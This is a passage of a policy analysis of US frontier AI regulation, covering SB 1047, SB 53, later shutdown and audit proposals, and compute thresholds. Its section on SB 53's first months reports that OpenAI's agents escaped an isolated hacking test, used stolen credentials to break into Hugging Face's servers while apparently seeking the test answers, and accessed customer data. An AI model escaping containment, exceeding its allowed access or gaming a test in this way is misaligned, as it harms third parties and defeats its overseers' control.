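### Open models after the veto

The Senate passed the bill 29 to 9 in its final vote, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. He had spoken of a possible "chilling effect", but in his veto message he did not mention open models and mainly objected that the bill regulated models by size instead of by how people use them. Mowshowitz didn't believe this was the real reason, and he warned that rules on particular uses would be much harder on open developers, who cannot stop users from breaking those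 rules. California's later frontier AI law, SB 53, did not regulate models by use.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 had already led to the closest thing to a test of the wider fear. It told the Commerce Department to study open-weight models and recommend what to do about them. If the order was a first step toward a ban, the study was an obvious place to recommend the next one. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published in July 2024, recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It advised the government to keep gathering evidence about the risks that open models add beyond those of closed models and other technology, and to be ready to act if the evidence changed.

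The report came out a week before Li's essay, so the federal government was advising against restrictions just as the fight over California's bill peaked. The report left restrictions possible, but the officials who wrote it did not recommend them, even though they were working under the order that critics had described as the start of a slippery slope.

Later federal measures also spared open models. The export rule of January 2025 exempted published weights, and the White House's voluntary review of new models will reportedly exclude open ones. Dahlkamp and colleagues reported this exclusion in August 2026 based on three unnamed sources, so it is not firm evidence of what the unpublished framework contains. If the report is right, a company that publishes its weights faces less federal scrutiny than one that keeps them private, the opposite of what critics of SB 1047 expected.

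That exemption may not last. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American ones, which may be why officials were willing to leave them out. An open model with the hacking ability of Mythos or Fable would alarm officials more than either of those did, because the Commerce Department could not recall it by sending a letter.

No US law appears to have restricted the publication of model weights since the veto. The pressure on open models now comes mostly from concern about China. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that called American companies' use of Chinese open models a security risk. The chairs recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

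These limits would depend on a model's origin and where companies use it. They would not make a developer liable for misuse, and the same report recommends building up American open models. But they could still affect open development more widely, because an American company that builds on a Chinese model and publishes the result would need to know whether its version counts as Chinese. Howard's example of Qwen 2 shows how much a cheap modification can change the original model.

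Critics of SB 1047 had also warned about China, but they feared that regulation would hold American developers back while Chinese ones caught up. Tech Policy Press expected the bill to leave the country dependent on a few firms selling closed models. California's governor vetoed the bill, and two years later committee chairs worried that American companies depended on open models from China. The veto did not prevent that dependence, though nobody can say whether the bill would have made it worse.

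### The verdicts

The prediction that SB 1047 would end the open release of frontier models cannot be tested, because the bill never took effect. The bill would probably have changed little at first, since almost no open model was near its threshold in 2024. By 2026 it could well have stopped an American company from releasing an open model with the hacking ability of Mythos. Both the critics' argument and the case for the bill are strongest for models like that.

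The general prediction that regulating frontier developers would lead to a ban on open models in the United States has not come true so far. Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 both took effect, and neither has led to a ban or to a law that makes open release impractical. They are a weak test of the liability argument, though, because neither makes developers liable for what other people do with a downloaded model. A court could still impose that liability under existing negligence law. If Congress adopted the House chairs' proposals, it would place a limited restriction on some open models, but because of rivalry with China, which has little to do with how critics predicted a ban would come about.

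## California's transparency law and the powers proposed after it

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and a year later he signed its replacement, SB 53, which imposes no liability for harm and has no shutdown rule. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. By November, Newsom was recommending that the state be able to order a dangerous model shut down. In between, AI agents had escaped from a test at OpenAI and hacked another company. A critic who had called the transparency law a first step toward stricter regulation could cite Newsom's shift as proof, but the hack may explain it just as well.

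### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the law's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Under California's law, a large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights, and uses national standards, international standards and industry best practices. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Each company writes its own rules, since the state does not decide what a safe model is, and it breaks the law if it doesn't follow them.

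When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and describe any part outside evaluators played. Because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from that internal use.

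According to a California Assembly committee analysis, any frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and must tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Members of the public can file reports too.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The main protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed such a risk might not qualify.

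Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking SB 53's reporting rules, and only from large developers, up to $1 million per violation. A developer violates the rules by failing to publish or send a required document, making false statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. The state cannot fine a company under SB 53 simply because its model hurt somebody, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages for such harm. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) describes SB 53 as having traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied.

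### A foot in the door, or a declared first step

The foot-in-the-door argument is that companies will accept a duty to publish because it burdens them little, and that the state will then add duties they would have fought had it proposed them first. Andrew Ng made a general version of this argument in 2023 when he warned about reporting requirements. President Trump made a similar prediction about state AI laws as a group when he complained about "50 Approvals" a little over two months after Newsom signed SB 53. Neither man said which laws would follow or when.

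The bill's history suggests a more specific prediction, that SB 53 would bring back the rules Newsom had vetoed in SB 1047, above all liability. This suspicion was reasonable because Senator Wiener had written both bills and had fought for liability in the first.

Supporters of regulation were fairly open about wanting more than transparency. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, came out three months before he signed SB 53. It stressed the importance of requiring third-party risk evaluations, because developers don't always volunteer information about their safety practices and testing, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. SB 53 did not require such evaluations, but one of its stated purposes is to alert policymakers to serious risks, which would be pointless if they were never going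 to act on the alerts.

By late 2026, people with quite different politics were describing the law as a beginning. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls SB 53 "a critical first step" that should not be "the final chapter". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (John Bailey, 2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

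Supporters who call a law a first step have announced that they plan to go further, so critics don't need to prove that they secretly wanted more, and deserve little credit for predicting that they will propose another law. Critics do need to show that passing SB 53 made the stronger law more likely than it would otherwise have been.

The plan was also conditional, at least in principle. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The California Assembly had quoted a similar warning in one of its analyses. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by collecting evidence first. That evidence could show that companies are managing the risks well and that California needs no further law.

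The evidence is likely to favor more regulation, because incident reports only cover what goes wrong. A long record with few incidents would be a good argument against new rules, but it would take years to build up, and one alarming incident can quickly change a legislator's mind.

### The first eleven months

Publishing a framework was not a big change for the leading companies. The legislature had found that major developers were already doing so voluntarily, although some gave inconsistent or insufficient information. SB 53 made the practice compulsory and let the state punish false statements.

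Outsiders cannot easily judge how well companies have complied with SB 53, because the incident reports are confidential and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing yearly summaries, with company names removed, until 2027. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced any penalty under the law.

The best-known incident of the year showed a large gap in the law. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment. Its agents escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state later alleged that about 700 agents took part in a two-and-a-half-day attack. Hugging Face concluded that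 the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack, which Wiener called a mistake. The law's definitions help explain why. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack on another company's servers that physically hurt nobody could therefore fall outside the reporting duty.

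OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, but the state learned about many other incidents by investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company on 30 September. His later complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations.

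California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, announcing the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he called the hack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

The suit's two main grounds are California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights the public shares. Both are much older than SB 53. In an interview for *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the arguments "novel" and "untested". She thought the hack showed that lawsuits were not enough,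 and wanted rules on testing, incident reports and outside audits.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000. A court could count the violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, an amount that could be far larger. By comparison, a large developer that failed to report one incident covered by SB 53 could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

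Singer and colleagues found the same weakness in the law. They want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, to build up the state's capacity to evaluate models, and to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. They consider much of the law's meaning still unsettled, including how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort the reports they receive.

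### From voluntary audits to emergency powers

In August 2026, OpenAI asked for California's SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Two laws on auditing followed in September. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk, but companies can choose whether to use them. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Connecticut and Virginia already had laws on independent verification, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

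On 18 September, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The order imposed no duty on any developer. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that he asked how to require outside evaluations and an emergency "kill switch", and how to have the frameworks that SB 53 requires independently verified. The kill switch came from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He also wanted the list of reportable incidents to include losses of control such as the recent hacks.

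Newsom released the agencies' recommendations on 18 November. The table compares them with the two earlier bills, using the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Reasonable care, under a plan the developer writes | The developer writes and follows its own framework | The state sets baseline standards |
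| Outside checks | Yearly audits | None required | Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Required | Required for a narrow list of incidents | Required for a wider list |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No rule | Developers need verified shutdown plans, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
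| Recursive self-improvement | No rule | No rule | The state can cap its development and use |
| Liability for harm | The attorney general can seek damages | No rule | Not among the announced proposals |

Some of the recommendations go further than SB 1047 did. Officials as well as developers could decide to shut a model down. A cap on recursive self-improvement would restrict a company's internal research, even if the company never released the resulting model.

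In the summary, the governor also promises baseline standards for "all AI developers". SB 1047's cost threshold would have exempted small developers, and the legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. If lawmakers applied the new phrase literally, small developers would face state safety standards that neither earlier bill would have imposed on them. But a bill could define the group much more narrowly than the press release does.

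The requirement for independent testing could resemble licensing, depending on how the legislature wrote it. If a company had to wait for a verifier's approval before training or releasing a model, it would need permission in practice, even if a private organization granted it. The rule would be closer to financial auditing if the company could go ahead while the verifier tested the model and reported problems to the state. The governor's summary is consistent with either version.

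None of this was law in early December. SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 are statutes, while the September order binds only state agencies and the November recommendations are not binding. The legislature's regular session had ended on 31 August. Newsom had floated a special session, and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier models, urged him to call one or use the powers he already had.

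Otherwise the decision passes to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027 and has promised to move quickly on legislation. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), he said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and that trust depends on "verification, not pinky promises". He was friendlier to the industry during the campaign. His campaign platform, *Artificial Intelligence*, promised firm guardrails but also a place for industry "at the table". His pledge makes a bill likely, but the final text may be weaker than the recommendations, as happened with both of Wiener's bills.

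### Whether SB 53 or the hacks caused the change

The attacks by AI agents explain the timing of Newsom's request for a shutdown rule better than SB 53 does. He rejected such a rule in 2024 and signed SB 53 without one in 2025. He then asked for one about eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Kuang attributes Newsom's change of mind to public alarm over attacks by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. That September, a researcher had also resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown.

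Newsom's office likewise presented the recommendations as a response to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. He may have had other motives, since Kuang describes him as a likely 2028 presidential contender and he used the announcement to attack Trump. But wanting to look tougher than Trump doesn't depend on SB 53 either.

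The main ideas were also older than the law. SB 1047 had included audits and a shutdown rule, and the experts' report of June 2025 had favored outside evaluations. In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the state prepared the official summary of a proposed ballot measure, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (California Attorney General, 2026). The measure would have created a seven-member commission to regulate the largest AI companies, which would have had to submit safety plans and notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities. People were therefore seeking stronger powers than SB 53's well before the July attack, and SB 53 had barely had time to influence them.

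Congress had passed no counterpart to SB 53, yet federal officials restricted models in June 2026, and the Senate's September draft included a power to block unsafe ones. Alarm about what the models could do was apparently enough to produce such proposals without a federal transparency law. SB 53 may still have influenced them, because people in Washington knew what California had done, and Singer and colleagues report that the law had already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

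SB 53 did make some of the recommendations easier to write, much as the first measure eased the next in Volokh's street camera example. Officials can ask an auditor to verify a company's safety framework because the law requires the company to have one. They can also widen the list of reportable incidents by amending a definition, without creating a reporting system.

SB 53's effect on state institutions is less clear. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports under the law, and Newsom made it one of the two agencies responsible for the recommendations. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined that office, so the state has gained at least one specialist in frontier AI policy. But both agencies existed before SB 53, and Newsom could have given them the same assignment without it.

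SB 813 and AB 1405 are more closely connected to the recommendation on compulsory audits. Within about two months of creating a voluntary verification system, California had an official recommendation to make verification mandatory. Thierer predicted in 2023 that federal agencies would gradually turn voluntary guidelines into requirements, and this looks like the same process at state level, though it isn't complete. The auditing laws may also create a profession with a financial interest in compulsory audits, which is one of the ways Volokh thought a law could shift political power. It is too early to tell whether that has happened, and Newsom's September order had already asked for outside evaluations while the auditing laws were new.

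The data collected under SB 53 seems to have contributed little to the case for a stronger law. OpenAI announced the most important incident itself, and Bonta learned about others through his investigation. The state keeps the reports confidential, so some may have influenced officials in private, but the publicly known evidence for a stronger law was that SB 53 had failed to cover the Hugging Face attack. A weak law can lead to a stronger one because people who have accepted its aim will want to fix its gaps. This partly supports the critics, but the push for a stronger law depended on a serious incident that revealed the gap.

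OpenAI's change of position probably had the same cause. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company asked for a stronger SB 53 after the hack. Its embarrassment over Hugging Face is the most obvious explanation, and the public was also demanding a response. Living with the law for eight months may also have made it seem less threatening.

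### Whether liability came back

The governor's summary of the recommendations does not include developer liability, the part of SB 1047 that its opponents feared most. Newsroom America and Rubio-Licht don't list it either. The recommendations would bring back audits and shutdown rules, but so far Newsom has not asked the legislature to restore the attorney general's power to seek damages under a special law on frontier models.

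State safety standards could still increase liability indirectly, because courts may treat a breach as evidence of carelessness, as Andreessen Horowitz's lawyer had argued about official guidelines. Ignoring a mandatory standard would weaken a company's position more than ignoring advice would, so opponents would have good reason to check how any 2027 bill would affect private lawsuits.

Bonta is already suing to hold OpenAI responsible for harm under existing law. His suit concerns what OpenAI's agents did during the company's own test, whereas critics of SB 1047 feared that developers would be liable for what strangers did with a downloaded model. If Bonta won, companies would have more reason to secure their tests, but open-weight developers would still not know whether a court would hold them liable for someone else's misuse.

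Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safety practices, and SB 53 could make such claims easier to prove because a published framework gives a prosecutor specific promises to compare with what a company did. Chilson had predicted that federal officials would use voluntary guidelines in this way. However, OpenAI was publishing safety commitments before SB 53 required them, and a state can also sue a company for breaking a voluntary promise. Unless Bonta relied on something that OpenAI would not have published without the law, the suit would not be evidence that SB 53 can lead to liability.

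### The verdicts

The prediction that SB 53 would bring back SB 1047's liability and shutdown rules has not come true so far. The proposals Newsom announced do not include liability rules, and the shutdown power is only a recommendation. Trump's prediction about approvals has not come true in California either, because no state law requires permission to train or release a frontier model.

The looser prediction that California would not stop at transparency has partly come true. Within a year of signing SB 53, Newsom also signed SB 813 and AB 1405. These laws are a modest version of what critics feared, since SB 813's verification is voluntary and AB 1405 mainly concerns the auditors. The prediction was also easy to make, because supporters treated SB 53 as a starting point.

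These verdicts could change within months if Becerra and the legislature act in early 2027. Mandatory checks on safety frameworks and broader incident reports would be partly a result of SB 53, because they would build directly on its text. A power to shut down models or cap recursive self-improvement would result much more from the incidents of 2026, and the shutdown power would come from a bill that Newsom vetoed before SB 53 existed.

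## Compute thresholds and new agencies: whether their reach grew

The stronger powers that California's agencies recommended in November 2026 would need a vote in the legislature. Some critics of AI laws worry more that the laws' reach could grow without a vote. Officials may have the power to lower a law's compute threshold, or the threshold may stay the same while training runs get bigger, until the law covers companies that nobody had in mind when it passed. An agency that starts by reading reports may also take on more work, which critics call mission creep.

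### How a fixed threshold catches more models

A simple formula gives the approximate computation needed to train a language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

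Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but well below the 10^26 in California's SB 53. A model with 62% more parameters (about 660 billion) and 62% more training tokens (about 25 trillion) would have reached California's threshold too.

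By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOPs, but very few above 10^26. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that the leading models have reached about 10^27, so both counts must be higher now. In 2025, the researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also estimated that a threshold kept at one-tenth of the largest training run would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

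Better training methods have the opposite effect. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 competed with leading models when it came out in December 2024. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens but uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each one, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that a compute threshold can burden developers who are nowhere near the frontier while missing smaller models with worrying abilities.

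Critics sometimes confused the two effects. In Andreessen Horowitz's interview about SB 1047, the investor Anjney Midha argued that cheaper computing and better algorithms would let much smaller models match a 10^26 model, so the bill "would quickly expand to cover many more models". Cheaper computing does have that effect, but better algorithms do only if the law covers models based on their capabilities. The spring drafts of SB 1047 also covered models with similar performance, so Midha's argument was sound for those drafts. The final text dropped that clause, so the bill would not have covered a small, efficient model, however capable it was.

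The interviewer added that an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill. This confuses a computer's speed with the total computation in a training run. At a billion operations per second, roughly what a G4 could manage, reaching 10^26 operations would take about three billion years. The G4 did exceed a real limit in 1999, when US export rules restricted computers by their speed. That example is more useful because officials responded by raising a threshold that technology had overtaken.

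### Who can move the threshold

The laws differ a good deal in how much freedom they give officials.

| Measure | Main threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | The Commerce Department, at any time |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | From 2027, a state agency could change the compute figure but not the cost |
| SB 53 | 10^26, with most duties only for companies above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, which gets yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
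| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | The legislature, though a new state office can write rules for carrying out the law |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object |

Of the bodies whose laws are still in force, the Commission has the most freedom to adjust its law's reach. It can raise or lower the threshold, and designate a model below it on other grounds, such as how many people use the model. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model should not be included.

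SB 1047's critics underestimated its fixed cost test. A state agency could have lowered the compute threshold to any level, but a model that cost less than $100 million to train would still have been exempt.

California's legislators considered giving officials more freedom in SB 53 but decided against it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a July 2025 draft that would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The attorney general could not have added companies with fewer resources or companies well behind the frontier. If such companies turned out to be dangerous, the attorney general would have had to report to the legislature and wait for a new law. The final version removed this rulemaking power. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Department of Technology can now only recommend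 changes to the definitions, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

A July 2026 guide for businesses in the National Law Review nevertheless predicts that the definitions "will likely expand over time" because the department has to review them every year. But a review could also raise the threshold, which would be the obvious recommendation if 10^26 came to cover ordinary models. Lawyers who advise companies on compliance also have some interest in telling them to expect broader rules.

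None of the thresholds in force appears to have changed by December 2026. The closest thing to a change under Executive Order 14110 was the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to exempt some of the computing clusters the order covered, but the department never finalized it. There is still little evidence, because the Department of Technology's first recommendations are not due until January 2027.

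### Revenue tests

While these laws were still bills, most changes to their scope narrowed them. SB 53 originally covered anyone who trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The Assembly committee proposed limiting it to companies with more than $100 million in yearly revenue, to protect small startups, and the final law applies its heaviest duties only above $500 million. One change broadened the scope. The July draft defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the final law lowered that number to 50.

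Revenue tests were partly the industry's own idea. Andreessen Horowitz, one of SB 1047's main opponents, recommends them in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* as a way to exempt what it calls "Little Tech". Their reach also grows much more slowly than that of compute thresholds. At 3% inflation, a fixed $500 million test would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years, while the compute used in leading training runs can grow tenfold in a few years.

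People disagree about how many startups could still reach $500 million in revenue. WIRED quotes Cesar Fernandez, who handles state government relations for Anthropic, as saying it is "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". The magazine responds that a handful of promising ones arguably could, since competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars. Both may be right, depending on whether a young company with that much revenue still counts as a startup.

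The federal proposals of 2026 follow the same pattern. The draft Great American AI Act would cover models trained with more than roughly 10^26 operations by companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) creates a category of "very large frontier developer" and counts a company's spending on AI development regardless of how the company accounts for it. Licensed outside organizations would assess these developers' safety practices, but the models themselves would not need a license.

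### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to deploy a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

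Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The amendments replaced the spending test with a revenue threshold of $500 million, dropped the ban on deployment, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The state kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also added an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to oversee large developers.

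Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes that no other US jurisdiction required this and says the three states' laws look deliberately coordinated. California's SB 1047 had included yearly audits, and the Assembly committee had proposed them for SB 53 from 2030, but the state left them out of the final version.

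Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 inspired the other two laws, but each state held its own vote. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on safety frameworks that also includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A critic could fairly call this a slippery slope from one state to the next, since California's law gave the others a text to start from. But New York made its law milder by copying California, while Illinois used California's law as a model and included a duty that California had rejected.

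The next step may be larger. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the Great American AI Act's definitions largely match those of the three states, but its fines could reach $1 million per day, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Anthropic, which has supported transparency laws, is also pressing states for tougher ones. Fernandez told WIRED that disclosure and self-reporting by companies are no longer enough for the strongest systems.

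### What the new bodies have done

Of the offices SB 1047 proposed, opponents most disliked the Frontier Model Division, which would have received developers' safety certificates, issued guidance and charged fees to fund its work. The legislature removed the division in August 2024 but moved some of its work to an existing agency. It also kept the bill's Board of Frontier Models, which would have had to approve changes to the compute threshold, and enlarged it from five members to nine. Opponents therefore won less than the division's removal suggests. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the board never met.

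SB 53 relies on existing agencies. The July 2025 draft would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, who also prosecutes violations, but the final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services. That office mostly deals with earthquakes, floods and fires, and it cannot approve or block a model. From 2027 the attorney general will also publish yearly summaries of whistleblowers' reports.

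The law creates one new body, a temporary consortium that must report by January 2027 on how to build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Under the July draft, the consortium would have 14 unpaid members and dissolve once it delivered the report.

The Office of Emergency Services has taken on one additional job, helping to write the November recommendations. Its role has grown slightly, from collecting reports to helping design stronger rules, but it cannot put any of its recommendations into effect.

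New York's office has more room to grow because it can write rules and charge fees to the companies it oversees. It also belongs to a financial regulator that is used to supervising firms closely. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has not yet had any reports to act on. Illinois relies mainly on private auditors to do the checking, and they would gain from wider coverage, as would the auditors in SB 1047.

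The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, is much bigger. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024. Linford's *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (2026) links to a report that the EU opened its first inquiry under the AI Act, into OpenAI and Anthropic, in mid-October 2026. An inquiry is an ordinary use of the powers the Act gave the Commission, so it isn't evidence of mission creep. A better example would be the Commission's November 2025 proposal to have the AI Office also supervise AI products whose maker built the underlying model, but there the Commission was asking legislators to amend the Act.

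The clearest candidate for mission creep in the United States is CAISI, the federal testing center. Its voluntary tests may have informed the compulsory export order against Anthropic, and the Great American AI Act would also have companies report incidents to the center. If officials did use voluntary test results to justify that order, companies would have good reason to be more careful about what they volunteer.

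### Sacks's objection to a 10^25 threshold

In October 2026, a draft federal bill that set the compute threshold at 10^25 leaked to the press. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, could not confirm who had written it. But Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, soon acknowledged the draft in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

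David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned on 17 October that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) shows his post. On 30 November he added that big companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. In August, Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) had quoted his related warning that models would have to wait in "long queues" for testing and approval.

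Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier. A model trained with that much computation uses about 1% of what today's leading models use, and Llama 3.1 405B was already well above that level in 2024.

Such a model is also fairly cheap to train. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second does 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, the final training run costs roughly the following.

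| Training compute | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $140 million |
| 10^27 | 700 million | $1.4 billion |

These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, but a well-funded startup can afford $14 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost less than $2 million after six years. So a 10^25 threshold with no other test would eventually cover many companies that are not considered frontier developers.

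"Most of Silicon Valley" is still a large overstatement, since most AI startups build products on models other companies trained. But the draft's wording gives Sacks a better argument than the one about growing training runs. Rijo reports that the draft counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. If a startup spends a few thousand dollars adapting Llama 3.1 405B, the adapted model has more than 10^25 operations behind it, nearly all of them Meta's, and a strict reader might say the startup has trained a frontier model. SB 1047 avoided this problem by making someone who fine-tuned a covered model responsible for it only above separate compute and cost thresholds. A similar rule would make the draft clearer.

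Even so, the revenue test would protect nearly all of these companies from the heaviest duties. The draft has two tiers, and by Rijo's account the duties to publish safety plans and pay for outside evaluations would fall on the biggest labs. Anthropic (2026) had proposed a similar approach in its June policy framework, which was meant to cover only very large developers, those with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* counted four companies that the framework would cover, and possibly Meta as a fifth. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress kept the 10^25 figure and dropped the revenue test.

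The EU's compute threshold has no revenue minimum, so it does reach startups. Epoch AI estimates that the French startup Mistral had trained a model above the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by mid-2024, when its revenue was far below $500 million. So far, though, the threshold has reached only startups with enough money to train very large models of their own.

### The verdict on mission creep

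The prediction that officials would use delegated powers to extend the rules to smaller developers has not come true so far. The Commerce Department had the most discretion, under Executive Order 14110, and its one proposal to change who had to report would have exempted some computing clusters. California removed the power from SB 53 before passing it. There is no way to know what officials would have done with SB 1047's threshold.

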